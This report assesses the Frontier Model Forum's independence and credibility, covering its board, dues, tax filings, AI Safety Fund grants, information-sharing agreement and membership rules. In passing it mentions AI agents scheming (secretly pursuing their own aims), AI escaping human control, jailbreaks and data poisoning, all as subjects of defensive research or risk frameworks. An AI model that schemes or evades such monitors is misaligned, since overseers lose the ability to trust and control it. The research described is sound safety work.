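# The independence and credibility of the Frontier Model Forum as an industry norm-setter

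## What is the Frontier Model Forum and what does it do?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit with six large artificial intelligence (AI) developers as members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the severe harm they could help cause, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid. The Forum supports research and runs a confidential channel for members to warn one another of dangers. It also publishes best practices for developers, which are its own recommendations and don't require agreement from anyone outside the Forum. The member firms fund the Forum and supply its board.

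### Founding and growth

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). They set four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with governments, academics and others, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. They also promised an advisory board to guide the Forum's strategy.

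In a Fortune article on the launch, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) called the Forum a "trade organization" and possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". A trade association is an organisation that companies in the same industry fund to serve their common interests. The Forum's funding fits this label. The Forum states on its website that it is funded by fees from member firms and that it is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues as distinct from charities.

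The Forum says on the same web page that it "does not engage in lobbying". Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He went on to advise policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI risks rather than create new ones. The Forum runs one of those channels. The advice may well be sound, but it shows that the Forum's policy against lobbying still allows it to make policy recommendations, including some in which it has a stake.

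Meserole had taken the post in October 2023. He came from outside the member firms, having directed the work on artificial intelligence and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), dated 25 October, announces his appointment and a new AI Safety Fund worth more than $10 million. At the same time, the Forum released its first paper, on red teaming, which the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* defines as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

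Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum says both first had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into their development process. Meserole still counted six members in his testimony two years later.

### Mandates and workstreams

The Forum now describes its work under three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It no longer lists the founders' fourth objective, which concerned climate change and cancer.

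The Forum has also narrowed the range of risks it addresses. In 2023 its founders wrote of "a wide range of potential risks", but it now concentrates on significant risks to public safety and security, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Bias and privacy are outside that focus, so the Forum's work, however trustworthy, does not give a full account of what a responsible developer does.

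It divides the work among standing programmes called workstreams. In an update of August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum listed five, and by the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) there were four:

- AI-Bio studies how models might help someone create a biological threat, and how to test for that.
- AI-Cyber asks the same about attacks on computer systems.
- AI Security is about protecting the models themselves, and the systems on which companies train and run them, from attackers.
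- Frontier AI Frameworks works on the policies in which developers state how they will manage severe risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a newer programme, on the misuse of models against nuclear and radiological facilities, among other threats.

Much of the Forum's published guidance concerns frontier AI frameworks, the last of the four listed in the annual report. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Every member of the Forum signed a commitment at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies had few precedents to work from, and the Forum set out to describe the elements these frameworks should share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*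 gives the longer-term aim as standard testing protocols, reporting requirements, and methods for checking whether safeguards work.

All the workstreams draw on member firms' staff and consult outside specialists. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, for example, mentions virologists, microbiologists and experts in pandemic preparedness. The Forum does not publish everything these groups discuss. A detailed account of how a model could help make a pathogen would be dangerous, so the Forum publishes on such subjects only after expert review. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that outsiders can judge the Forum's biological and cyber work only from what its reviewers release.

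### What it publishes

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, five public comments, a research update and Meserole's testimony.

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of warnings and lessons. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

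The brief then recommends that lawmakers define reportable incidents narrowly, with input from the companies that will have to report, that deadlines leave time for thorough analysis, and that taking part in voluntary sharing not trigger a duty to report. The Forum gives reasons for each recommendation. It argues, for instance, that too many trivial reports can obscure serious ones, and that companies will say less in a voluntary channel if sharing exposes them to regulators. Each recommendation would also reduce the burden on the firms that fund the Forum. This doesn't prove bias, since a rule can suit a company and still be right, but it does mean that outsiders have to weigh the reasons rather than accept the recommendations on the Forum's authority.

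The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports explain in more detail how to carry out a frontier AI framework. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) starts from the steps these frameworks have in common. The developer identifies the main risks and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for closer scrutiny or stronger protection. It then tests whether a model has reached a threshold and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them. Every member firm names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its framework, but the Forum acknowledges that setting and testing thresholds for them can be difficult.

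Public comments are replies to government requests for views. On 9 March 2026 the Forum answered one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, about the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. All five comments on the list went to US authorities.

A recent release, a scale for rating jailbreaks, does not fit these types neatly. Jailbreaks are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the scale as a preliminary first version and invites public comment until 21 December 2026. Ferreira (2026) reported on the scale on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

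### Research grants

The Forum carries out its science mandate mainly through the AI Safety Fund. The fund's money came from the four founding firms and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the Forum's annual report, the fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

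One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, and measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the questions.

The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, initially administered the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. There is no longer an intermediary between the companies' association and the researchers, although the Forum did not choose to remove it.

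### The information-sharing agreement

Competitors have good reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses in their products, and antitrust law makes them careful about what they tell one another. The Forum spent about a year with the member firms' experts and lawyers working out what they could safely exchange. All the member firms then signed an agreement, which the Forum made public on 28 March 2025. Sharing under it is voluntary, and only members take part. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

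- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, the planting of corrupt material in the data from which a model learns.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might pass on what it knows about an attacker or a method of attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with making weapons, skill at cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously.

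If one firm discovers a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, the agreement allows but does not require it to share the technique. Recipients can use it to repair their safeguards or design better tests, but not for ordinary commercial purposes. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reports that member firms have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It planned to publish more about these later in the year and to test sharing with frontier developers outside its membership.

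The update gives no count of the items shared and no example of a firm fixing a flaw because another firm had reported it. In May the Forum wrote of "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. Confidentiality explains some of this, since people could use a published jailbreak, but a total alone would reveal nothing sensitive. The evidence supports the conclusion that a working channel exists among six companies, but only the participants can judge how much safer it has made their models. In 2023 the founders had also wanted to include governments and other interested parties in the exchange. As of May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments.

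### Best practice, good practice and who writes them

The Forum's documents are not binding by themselves, so a company breaks no law merely by disregarding an issue brief. The documents can still matter, because a best practice can become a requirement.

Good practice, as distinct from best practice, is a way of controlling a risk that regulators, courts or informed outsiders accept as the benchmark for judging a company. Suppose an association of swimming-pool operators recommends one lifeguard for every 50 swimmers. At first, that ratio is only a best practice. It becomes good practice if safety inspectors later begin to fault pools that have fewer lifeguards. But the inspectors might instead settle on one for every 25 swimmers, and a pool that had followed its association's recommendation would then fall short.

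Authorship matters because, if inspectors adopt the association's figure, the pool operators have helped decide how much they must spend on lifeguards and how much danger swimmers must accept. Similarly, the Forum's May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, describes an emerging industry consensus on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. If a regulator adopted that threshold, the companies that build the models would have played a large part in setting the level of safety the public can demand of them. They know more than almost anyone about how the models behave, which is a strong argument for involving them, but they would also bear the cost of a stricter threshold.

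One answer to this problem is the consensus standard, which a body adopts under published rules on who may take part, how votes are balanced and how objections are answered. Companies usually have a say in these standards, but so do others. The Forum's mandate is to support the development of standards, and it presents its briefs as emerging practice and preliminary guidance. It can still act as a norm-setter, a body whose documents others use to decide what a responsible company should do, even if those documents have no legal force.

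Whether outsiders should use the Forum's documents in that way depends on how independent and credible the Forum is. A body is independent if it can reach and publish conclusions its funders dislike without losing its money, staff or mandate. It is credible to the extent that informed outsiders have good reason to rely on its norms. Independence helps credibility, but a body that isn't independent can still earn some credibility if other people can check its work. For example, AI companies helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, but a regulator who doubts it can run the questions and look at the answers. Nobody outside the six firms can similarly check the claim that information sharing has made their models safer.

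## Who runs the Forum and who pays for it?

The member firms choose the Forum's directors and provide nearly all its income. Most of the public detail comes from the Forum's first Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It covers July 2023 to June 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes tax data on non-profits, lists the Forum's answers under employer identification number 93-3755892, but has no later return for the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* includes a one-page financial summary for the year to June 2025.

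### The board

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with one class of voting members, and each voting member may appoint one director. In the return the Forum reported that no governance decisions need the members' approval, so on paper the board is free to act once the firms have chosen it. In practice this freedom means little, because the directors are the firms' own employees. The annual report of December 2025 lists six:

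| Member firm | Director | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
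| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Judging by their titles, four of the six work in policy or public affairs, if Sellitto's "global affairs" counts. Crampton's job is the closest to safety work, and Foster's role is unclear from her title. None of the six has a title in safety research or model testing.

People in policy jobs represent their company to governments, so they are probably better than most engineers at predicting how a regulator will read a document. This is useful to the Forum, which wants regulators to read its documents. Their job also gives them a reason to ask how much a recommendation would burden their employer if it became a rule.

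The firms can change their representatives. Of the four company directors in place at the end of the first tax year, only Sellitto and Crampton were still on the board in December 2025. Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum about six weeks before that tax year ended, but the tax return listed no director from either company.

### "Independent" directors

The Forum reported five voting directors at the end of June 2024 and counted four of them as independent, but most of the five appear to have had ties to the member firms.

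The Forum had no choice about the definition. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* tells organisations that they must use the definition in the form's instructions, and warns that it differs from other meanings of the word. The definition has four conditions, and NRC Health's *Downloadable Takeaway Definition of Independent Director* (2023), a guide for healthcare boards, notes that all four must hold throughout the tax year:

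1. The director received no pay as an officer or employee of the organisation or of a related organisation.
2. The director received no more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor. Reimbursed expenses and reasonable fees for serving on the board don't count towards this limit, as Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025) explains.
3. Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction that the organisation must report on Schedule L, an attachment to the return. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* gives loans and grants to directors as examples.
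4. Neither the director nor a family member took part in a similar transaction with a related organisation.

All four conditions concern what a director gets from the non-profit. A salary from Google or Microsoft would matter only if the company were a related organisation, which broadly means that either the company or the Forum controls the other, or a third party controls both. No single firm appoints a majority of the board, and the Forum reported no related organisations. An Anthropic executive who takes no money from the Forum therefore passes the test.

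The fifth voting director seems to have been Chris Meserole, the executive director. The return lists him as both a director and an officer, and he is the only person listed whom the Forum paid. If he was the fifth director, the four directors on the member firms' payrolls counted as independent, and the one who had come from outside the firms did not. The IRS count helps identify directors who enrich themselves at a non-profit's expense, but it doesn't measure whether directors can disagree with the companies that employ them.

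Meserole does not appear among the board members in the annual report, so he may no longer have a vote.

### Internal policies

The Forum reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy and monitored compliance. Every director must sign a statement each year that they have read the policy and agree to follow it, and certain people must also disclose financial interests and family relationships that could create a conflict. Such a policy can catch a director who steers a contract to a relative's company. It is much less useful against the conflict that matters most here, because the board already knows that Meta, for example, employs one of the directors, and the firms gave their employees board seats to represent company interests.

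The Forum reported in its tax return that it had no whistleblower policy and that no independent accountant had audited, compiled or reviewed its financial statements, although an outside accounting firm prepared the return. Federal tax law requires none of these things of organisations like the Forum, and the Forum explained in the return that it had spent its first year writing its basic governing documents. It hired its first employee besides Meserole only in March 2024, and an audit would have been a large expense for such a small office.

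The missing whistleblower policy is a more serious gap. If a member firm pressed a Forum employee to soften a finding, the employee could complain to Meserole or to the board, but the firm has a representative on the board, and in June 2024 the Forum had no written policy against retaliation. It may have adopted one since. Its return for the following year was due by May 2026 even with the usual extension, and US law requires the Forum to give a copy to anyone who asks.

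The Forum reported that "independent persons," whom it did not name, used data on comparable jobs to set the executive director's salary. If these were the directors whom the IRS counts as independent, employees of the member firms decided what Meserole earns.

### Dues and savings

Membership dues brought in exactly $2,000,000 in the year to June 2024. All other income came to $1,096, of which $2 was investment income.

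Since the Forum had four members for nearly all of that year, equal shares would have been $500,000 each. This is an inference, because the Forum doesn't publish what each firm pays, but two other figures fit it. At the end of June 2024, the Forum was still waiting for exactly $500,000 in payments. In the following year, it had six members and revenue of $3.0 million, or $500,000 per firm.

If members paid equal shares, losing one firm would have cost the Forum a quarter of its income in the first year, and would cost it a sixth with six members. One member's share is trivial for companies of this size, so none needs to leave to save money, but it would pay for several of the Forum's staff.

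The Forum has some savings to absorb such a loss. In the first year it spent $1,026,420, including about $402,000 on staff, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. It finished the year with net assets of $974,676, but more than half of that was the $500,000 it had not yet received. Its cash of about $403,000 would have covered less than five months of spending at the same rate, which was unusually low because the Forum had almost no staff for much of the year. The Forum gives the next year's spending in its annual report only as percentages, with 61% going to programmes, 35% to administration and 4% to development. Without a total, outsiders can't calculate whether the savings grew.

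The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page says that firms that join must commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. This gives the Forum another protection, because a member can't stop paying over a draft it dislikes without breaking that commitment. If the same term applied to the founders from July 2023, it ended in July 2026. For Amazon and Meta, it would last until May 2027.

Suppose Meserole wanted to publish a brief concluding that developers should allow more time between testing a model and releasing it. If only one firm releases its models too quickly, it holds only one of the six board seats, and its rivals may be happy to see it slow down. If that firm left, the Forum could survive by cutting its budget or spending its savings. But if all six firms release their models too quickly, no board member has an obvious reason to support the brief. The board oversees Meserole's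 work and could presumably replace him, and the Forum has no other income to keep it going without the firms' money. Much also depends on how the Forum approves its documents, since a unanimity rule would give any single firm a veto.

The Forum's finances therefore give it some protection if one member is unhappy, but very little if all of them are. This is a serious weakness in a norm-setter. Competitors often have reasons to expose one another's failings, so outsiders most need an independent body when every company would save money by doing less, such as by skipping expensive tests or withholding embarrassing results.

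### Lobbying and tax status

Charities face limits on how much they can lobby. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) business league, which can't distribute profits to private individuals but can lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its members' industry. The Forum says it does not lobby, but tax law doesn't require this, so its board could presumably change the policy without endangering its tax status.

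The Forum's tax return is consistent with the policy. In it, the Forum said it had spent $2,000 or less on lobbying, all of it in-house. An organisation that spent nothing could give the same answer. The IRS asks about this because companies can't deduct the part of their dues that pays for lobbying.

The Forum does nonetheless advise the government. Its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) responds to draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models from the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) concerns a planned standard for testing and evaluating AI systems, and its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) concerns voluntary guidelines for securing AI agents. These are technical subjects on which an agency should consult developers.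 The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) is closer to politics, because it went to the White House science office while the administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, a national policy programme.

Whether any of this is lobbying depends on the definition. Federal lobbying disclosure law generally excludes written comments that answer a public request, so the Forum's statement is legally defensible. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino in 2023 that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. That definition covers the Forum, along with a university that answers the same request.

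For an official reading these comments, it matters more whose views they contain. In its September 2025 letter to NIST, the Forum said it was drawing on its member firms' technical expertise and on the consensus it had developed. NIST was therefore hearing a position agreed among competitors, which is useful evidence of what the industry can accept but weaker evidence of what the public needs. The Forum discloses the connection by calling itself "industry-supported" in all four comments.

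Fagan puts the burden of preventing undue influence on policymakers rather than on the companies or their association. He also thinks regulators will always know less than the people who build the systems. Both points seem right, so officials have to discount the industry's advice without always knowing enough to judge by how much.

### The advisory board

At the launch, the founders promised an advisory board to help guide strategy, which would have given outsiders a formal role. The Frontier Model Forum said on its website that it would set up the board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds. The four companies repeated the promise in October 2023, when they announced Meserole's appointment (Reuters, 2023).

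Eleven months later, in September 2024, the board was still only planned. The Frontier Model Forum wrote on its website that a global advisory board, including leaders from academia and civil society, "will" inform its work, which is a smaller role than guiding strategy. By September 2026 that sentence was no longer on the website. The Forum now describes its governance as an executive director and an operating board of member representatives.

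The annual report doesn't mention an advisory board either. The Forum very likely never formed one, although it doesn't seem to have announced that it had dropped the idea.

Outside advisers on an advisory board could have objected publicly to the Forum's priorities, or resigned over them, at little risk to their careers, which a company's policy director can hardly do. But the board would have had no vote and no control over the money, so its absence does not explain the Forum's dependence on its members. The Forum does consult outsiders in other ways, including at meetings about every two months between biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms. People at those meetings can correct a technical mistake, but they have no standing role in deciding which subjects the Forum takes up.

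### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has awarded more money than the Forum itself has received in dues. The fund's two rounds of grants total about $9.2 million, while the Forum's revenue for its first two years was $5 million.

The fund's donors include the four founding firms, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. When the companies announced the fund, OpenAI said that the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed. Later lists include the foundation without that qualification. The Forum names the donors but doesn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fund came from the companies.

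While the Meridian Institute ran the fund, the fund was somewhat independent of the companies. Its advisory committee consisted of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes Meridian as administering the fund "independently". The Forum also reported no contributions and no grants in its return for that year, so the money was not on its books. The first grants went to researchers whom the fund had invited to apply, for work on testing models' capabilities and risks.

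The second round was an open competition. The fund called for proposals in late 2024, while Meridian still ran it, and received more than 100. The Forum had taken over by the time the winners were chosen, and it named them in December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They include the California Institute of Technology, the University of Toronto and two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. The Forum refers to "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers, and the fund's current page does not mention an advisory committee.

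The change matters because some of this research could embarrass the companies. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues aims of its own. If the monitors detected scheming by a member firm's agent, the finding would reflect badly on a company with a seat on the grant-maker's board. The Forum can't easily take back money it has already paid, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant still has a reason to keep the funder happy. SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and Nemesys Insights, which wrote about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats, had both received money from the fund before they won grants in the second round.

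None of this is evidence that the Forum has favoured friendly researchers. The open call and the published list of winners make favouritism easier to detect, and universities and specialist laboratories have reputations to protect. The amount of money still at risk is also limited. The Forum has put the fund's total at more than $10 million in some places and at $12 million in others, which would leave about $1 million to $3 million before administrative costs. It plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. The Forum will have more influence over these last grants than over the earlier ones, since it can now define the obstacles as well as choose the researchers.

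### The case for an independent secretariat

The Forum's small staff can have some independence even though dues fund their work. The Forum reported that each company director spent about one hour a week on Forum work, while Meserole spent 40. Part-time directors depend on the staff to propose subjects, choose experts and write drafts, and whoever writes the first draft usually has considerable influence over the final one. Meserole also came from a research institute and could presumably find work outside the industry again, so he has less to fear from a dispute than an employee of a member firm.

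A member would also lose more than it gained by leaving. It would lose access to the confidential exchange of information about jailbreaks and other threats, and it would have to explain to journalists and governments why it had left a safety organisation, so a threat to leave over one unwelcome paragraph would not be very convincing.

The firms also have reasons to want an honest Forum. If officials saw it as a mouthpiece, its documents would lose most of their value to the companies that pay for them. And since a disaster caused by one firm's model could lead to harsh rules for all six, each has an interest in norms that restrain the others. Both incentives are weaker for measures that would be expensive for every member and whose absence outsiders would not notice.

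A body funded by industry can still be independent, whatever research on funding bias shows about the usual effect. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its money from fees on the banks and other financial firms it regulates. But those firms must pay for as long as they stay in business, and the government appoints the authority's board. The Forum's members pay voluntarily and appoint its directors. Its staff can act independently for as long as the members tolerate it, and may use that freedom well, but they have no guarantee that it will last through a serious disagreement with the firms as a group.

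## Which companies may join and who is left out?

Member firms appoint the Forum's directors and fund its work, so the membership rules largely determine whose interests it has to serve. Only companies that can build frontier models, or run them for customers on a large scale, are eligible, which excludes every university, charity and user group. Several capable AI developers are also missing, and the eligibility rule doesn't explain why.

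### The entry criteria

The Frontier Model Forum publishes five membership requirements on its website. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale. Because of the "or", a cloud company that mainly sells access to other developers' models could qualify. So could a company whose own best model isn't finished. When Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum said they had to be "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. The founders' 2023 announcement was stricter, limiting membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" such models, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki.

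An applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. A frontier AI framework would probably satisfy most of this. The requirement is easy to meet, though it excludes a company whose leaders dismiss the dangers. It is also slightly broader than the Forum's own agenda, which leaves out societal problems such as bias.

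On paper, the most demanding requirement is that a company have a process for reviewing the safety of its models throughout their life, with evidence that this "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The company doesn't have to show that a review has ever delayed anything, so one whose committee has the power to stop a release would meet the requirement even if the committee had approved every model so far. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numerical values that let anyone run a copy. These developers have to rely mostly on reviews before release, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

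Applicants must support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. The Forum sets no minimum level of support, and its criteria don't require companies to publish the results of third-party evaluations.

Finally, a company must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to paying fees for at least three years. At the likely rate, the fees would total about $1.5 million, which any company able to train a frontier model can afford.

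The Forum doesn't say who decides whether an applicant meets these criteria. It gives an email address for enquiries, but no procedure, timetable or right of appeal, and it did not publish the evidence that Amazon and Meta submitted. According to its tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members". This could mean that the existing firms vote on applicants, but the rest of the sentence is about each firm's board seat, so "members" may mean only board members. In either case, the decision very probably belongs to the firms or to the directors they appoint. An applicant therefore needs the approval of its competitors, and the criteria are loose enough for them to justify either accepting or rejecting it.

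### What counts as a frontier model

The founders first defined frontier models narrowly. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) described them as models in development that "will exceed existing model capabilities". Read strictly, this covers only companies developing models more capable than any that already exist.

The Frontier Model Forum now uses a more generous test for membership. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, based on either a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to include more of the organisations that could contribute to its work.

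If a company applied on 5 December 2026, its model would have to beat every model that had been in wide use since 5 December 2025 or earlier. These include Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025. The company's model would not have to beat newer ones.

*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) written testimony to Congress, gives scores that show roughly how high this bar is. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best models scored about 60% at the start of 2025 and around 80% at the start of 2026. The bar for December 2026 should be close to 80%. Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos, a model from April 2026, so Anthropic passes easily. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon almost certainly pass too, because they are about a year newer than the models they have to beat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*,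 a public record of safety tests, lists them under 17 and 18 November 2026.

Meta's case is a little less clear. Meta says in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were added. Assessments of high-risk capabilities count under the Forum's definition, but reaching a threshold that Meta set for itself isn't the same as outperforming older models. Meta probably meets the definition, but this isn't proven. Amazon and Microsoft are less known for their own models, but both sell other developers' frontier models through their cloud businesses, which should be enough because the criterion accepts deployment.

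Developers outside the Forum would also meet the definition. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, testified alongside Meserole in June 2026 and, according to Legis1, acknowledged that open-weight models lag the frontier by only a few months. If the lag is four months, an open-weight model released in December 2026 would be about as good as the best models of August 2026 and clearly better than any model from December 2025. Any laboratory that trails the leaders by clearly less than a year can meet the definition.

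Who qualifies is still open to argument, because the Forum doesn't name the benchmarks or say how many of them an applicant has to win. The three leading models of early 2026 all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so that test can't show which of them outperforms the others. The people who rule on the application presumably also choose the tests.

### Members in late 2026

The latest first-hand confirmation of the full membership dates from 4 June 2026, when Meserole named the six firms, including Meta, to the House subcommittee. He did so in his written testimony and again under oath, according to the transcript by Hendrix (2026) in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

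Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum announced its scale for rating jailbreaks with statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. This doesn't show that Meta has left, since a company can be missing from a press announcement for many reasons and the Forum did not present the five as its whole membership. The Forum's homepage is no more reliable as a membership list. In August 2026 it listed only the four founders, omitting both Meta and Amazon, although Amazon said in November that it had helped develop the scale.

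As of September 2026, the news list on the Frontier Model Forum's website showed no new members after May 2024 and no departures at all. Meta was a member in June 2026, and there is no public sign that it has left since, but also no later confirmation that it remains.

### Developers outside the Forum

In 2023, the founders called on other companies to join them, but only two have. The most conspicuous American absentee is xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Futurism noted at the launch that xAI and Meta were both missing, but Meta joined within a year. Neither xAI nor the Forum seems to have said why xAI has not joined or whether it ever applied.

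xAI's safety record would have given the Forum a reason to hesitate before admitting it. In July 2025, Fortune reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025). The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. Other laboratories had drawn criticism for publishing their reports late, a lesser failing than publishing none.

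Since then xAI has produced more of the documents that the criteria require. In its December 2025 frontier AI framework, xAI (2025) discussed the risks of bioterrorism and of AI escaping human control, and referred to "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum", giving red-teaming protocols as an example. In a newer version, effective June 2026, xAI (2026) again explained how it plans to reduce "significant risks" from its models.

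In September 2026 xAI also signed White House commitments on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the other signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, which, like xAI, is not a Forum member. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, which are both members, attended but did not sign. A company's absence from the Forum is therefore a poor indicator of its willingness to make safety commitments.

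Mistral, the best-known French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, are also outside the Forum. Both signed the Seoul commitment to publish a frontier AI framework, so neither rejects the basic idea. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Cohere as a competitor that has pushed back against the leading companies' proposals for regulation. The five companies in the study all belong to the Forum, but the pushback it describes is against their proposals, not the Forum's entry rules.

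In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched a separate alliance to promote open AI development. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* suggested that the Forum's four founders might have stayed out of the alliance because they already belonged to the Forum. Meta joined the Forum five months later, so a company can belong to both. By then Meta had also published the weights of its main models, which evidently did not disqualify it.

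No Chinese developer is a member, although the published criteria don't mention nationality. The Forum has given no reason, but Meserole's testimony suggests some. He warned that foreign rivals were training models on the outputs of more powerful ones, on an industrial scale and in breach of the owners' terms. This practice, called adversarial distillation, gives the copy the original's abilities without its safeguards. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control law. The members could hardly send details of their models' weaknesses to laboratories they suspect of copying those models, and doing so might be illegal. Admitting a Chinese developer would also hurt the Forum politically. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, described the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a danger to the United States.

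### Suspension and expulsion

The Forum has not published a rule for suspending or expelling members, and there is no public record of it doing either. Its bylaws may contain such a rule. The criteria on its website cover only what a company must show to join, and the Forum doesn't say that it checks them again afterward, so a company that dissolved its safety review committee after joining might remain a member.

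This gap is significant because expulsion is one of the few penalties a voluntary association can impose. Futurism called the Forum "mostly symbolic" in 2023 because no government could enforce its rules with fines or sanctions. Losing membership would at least embarrass a company and cut it off from its rivals' warnings about jailbreaks.

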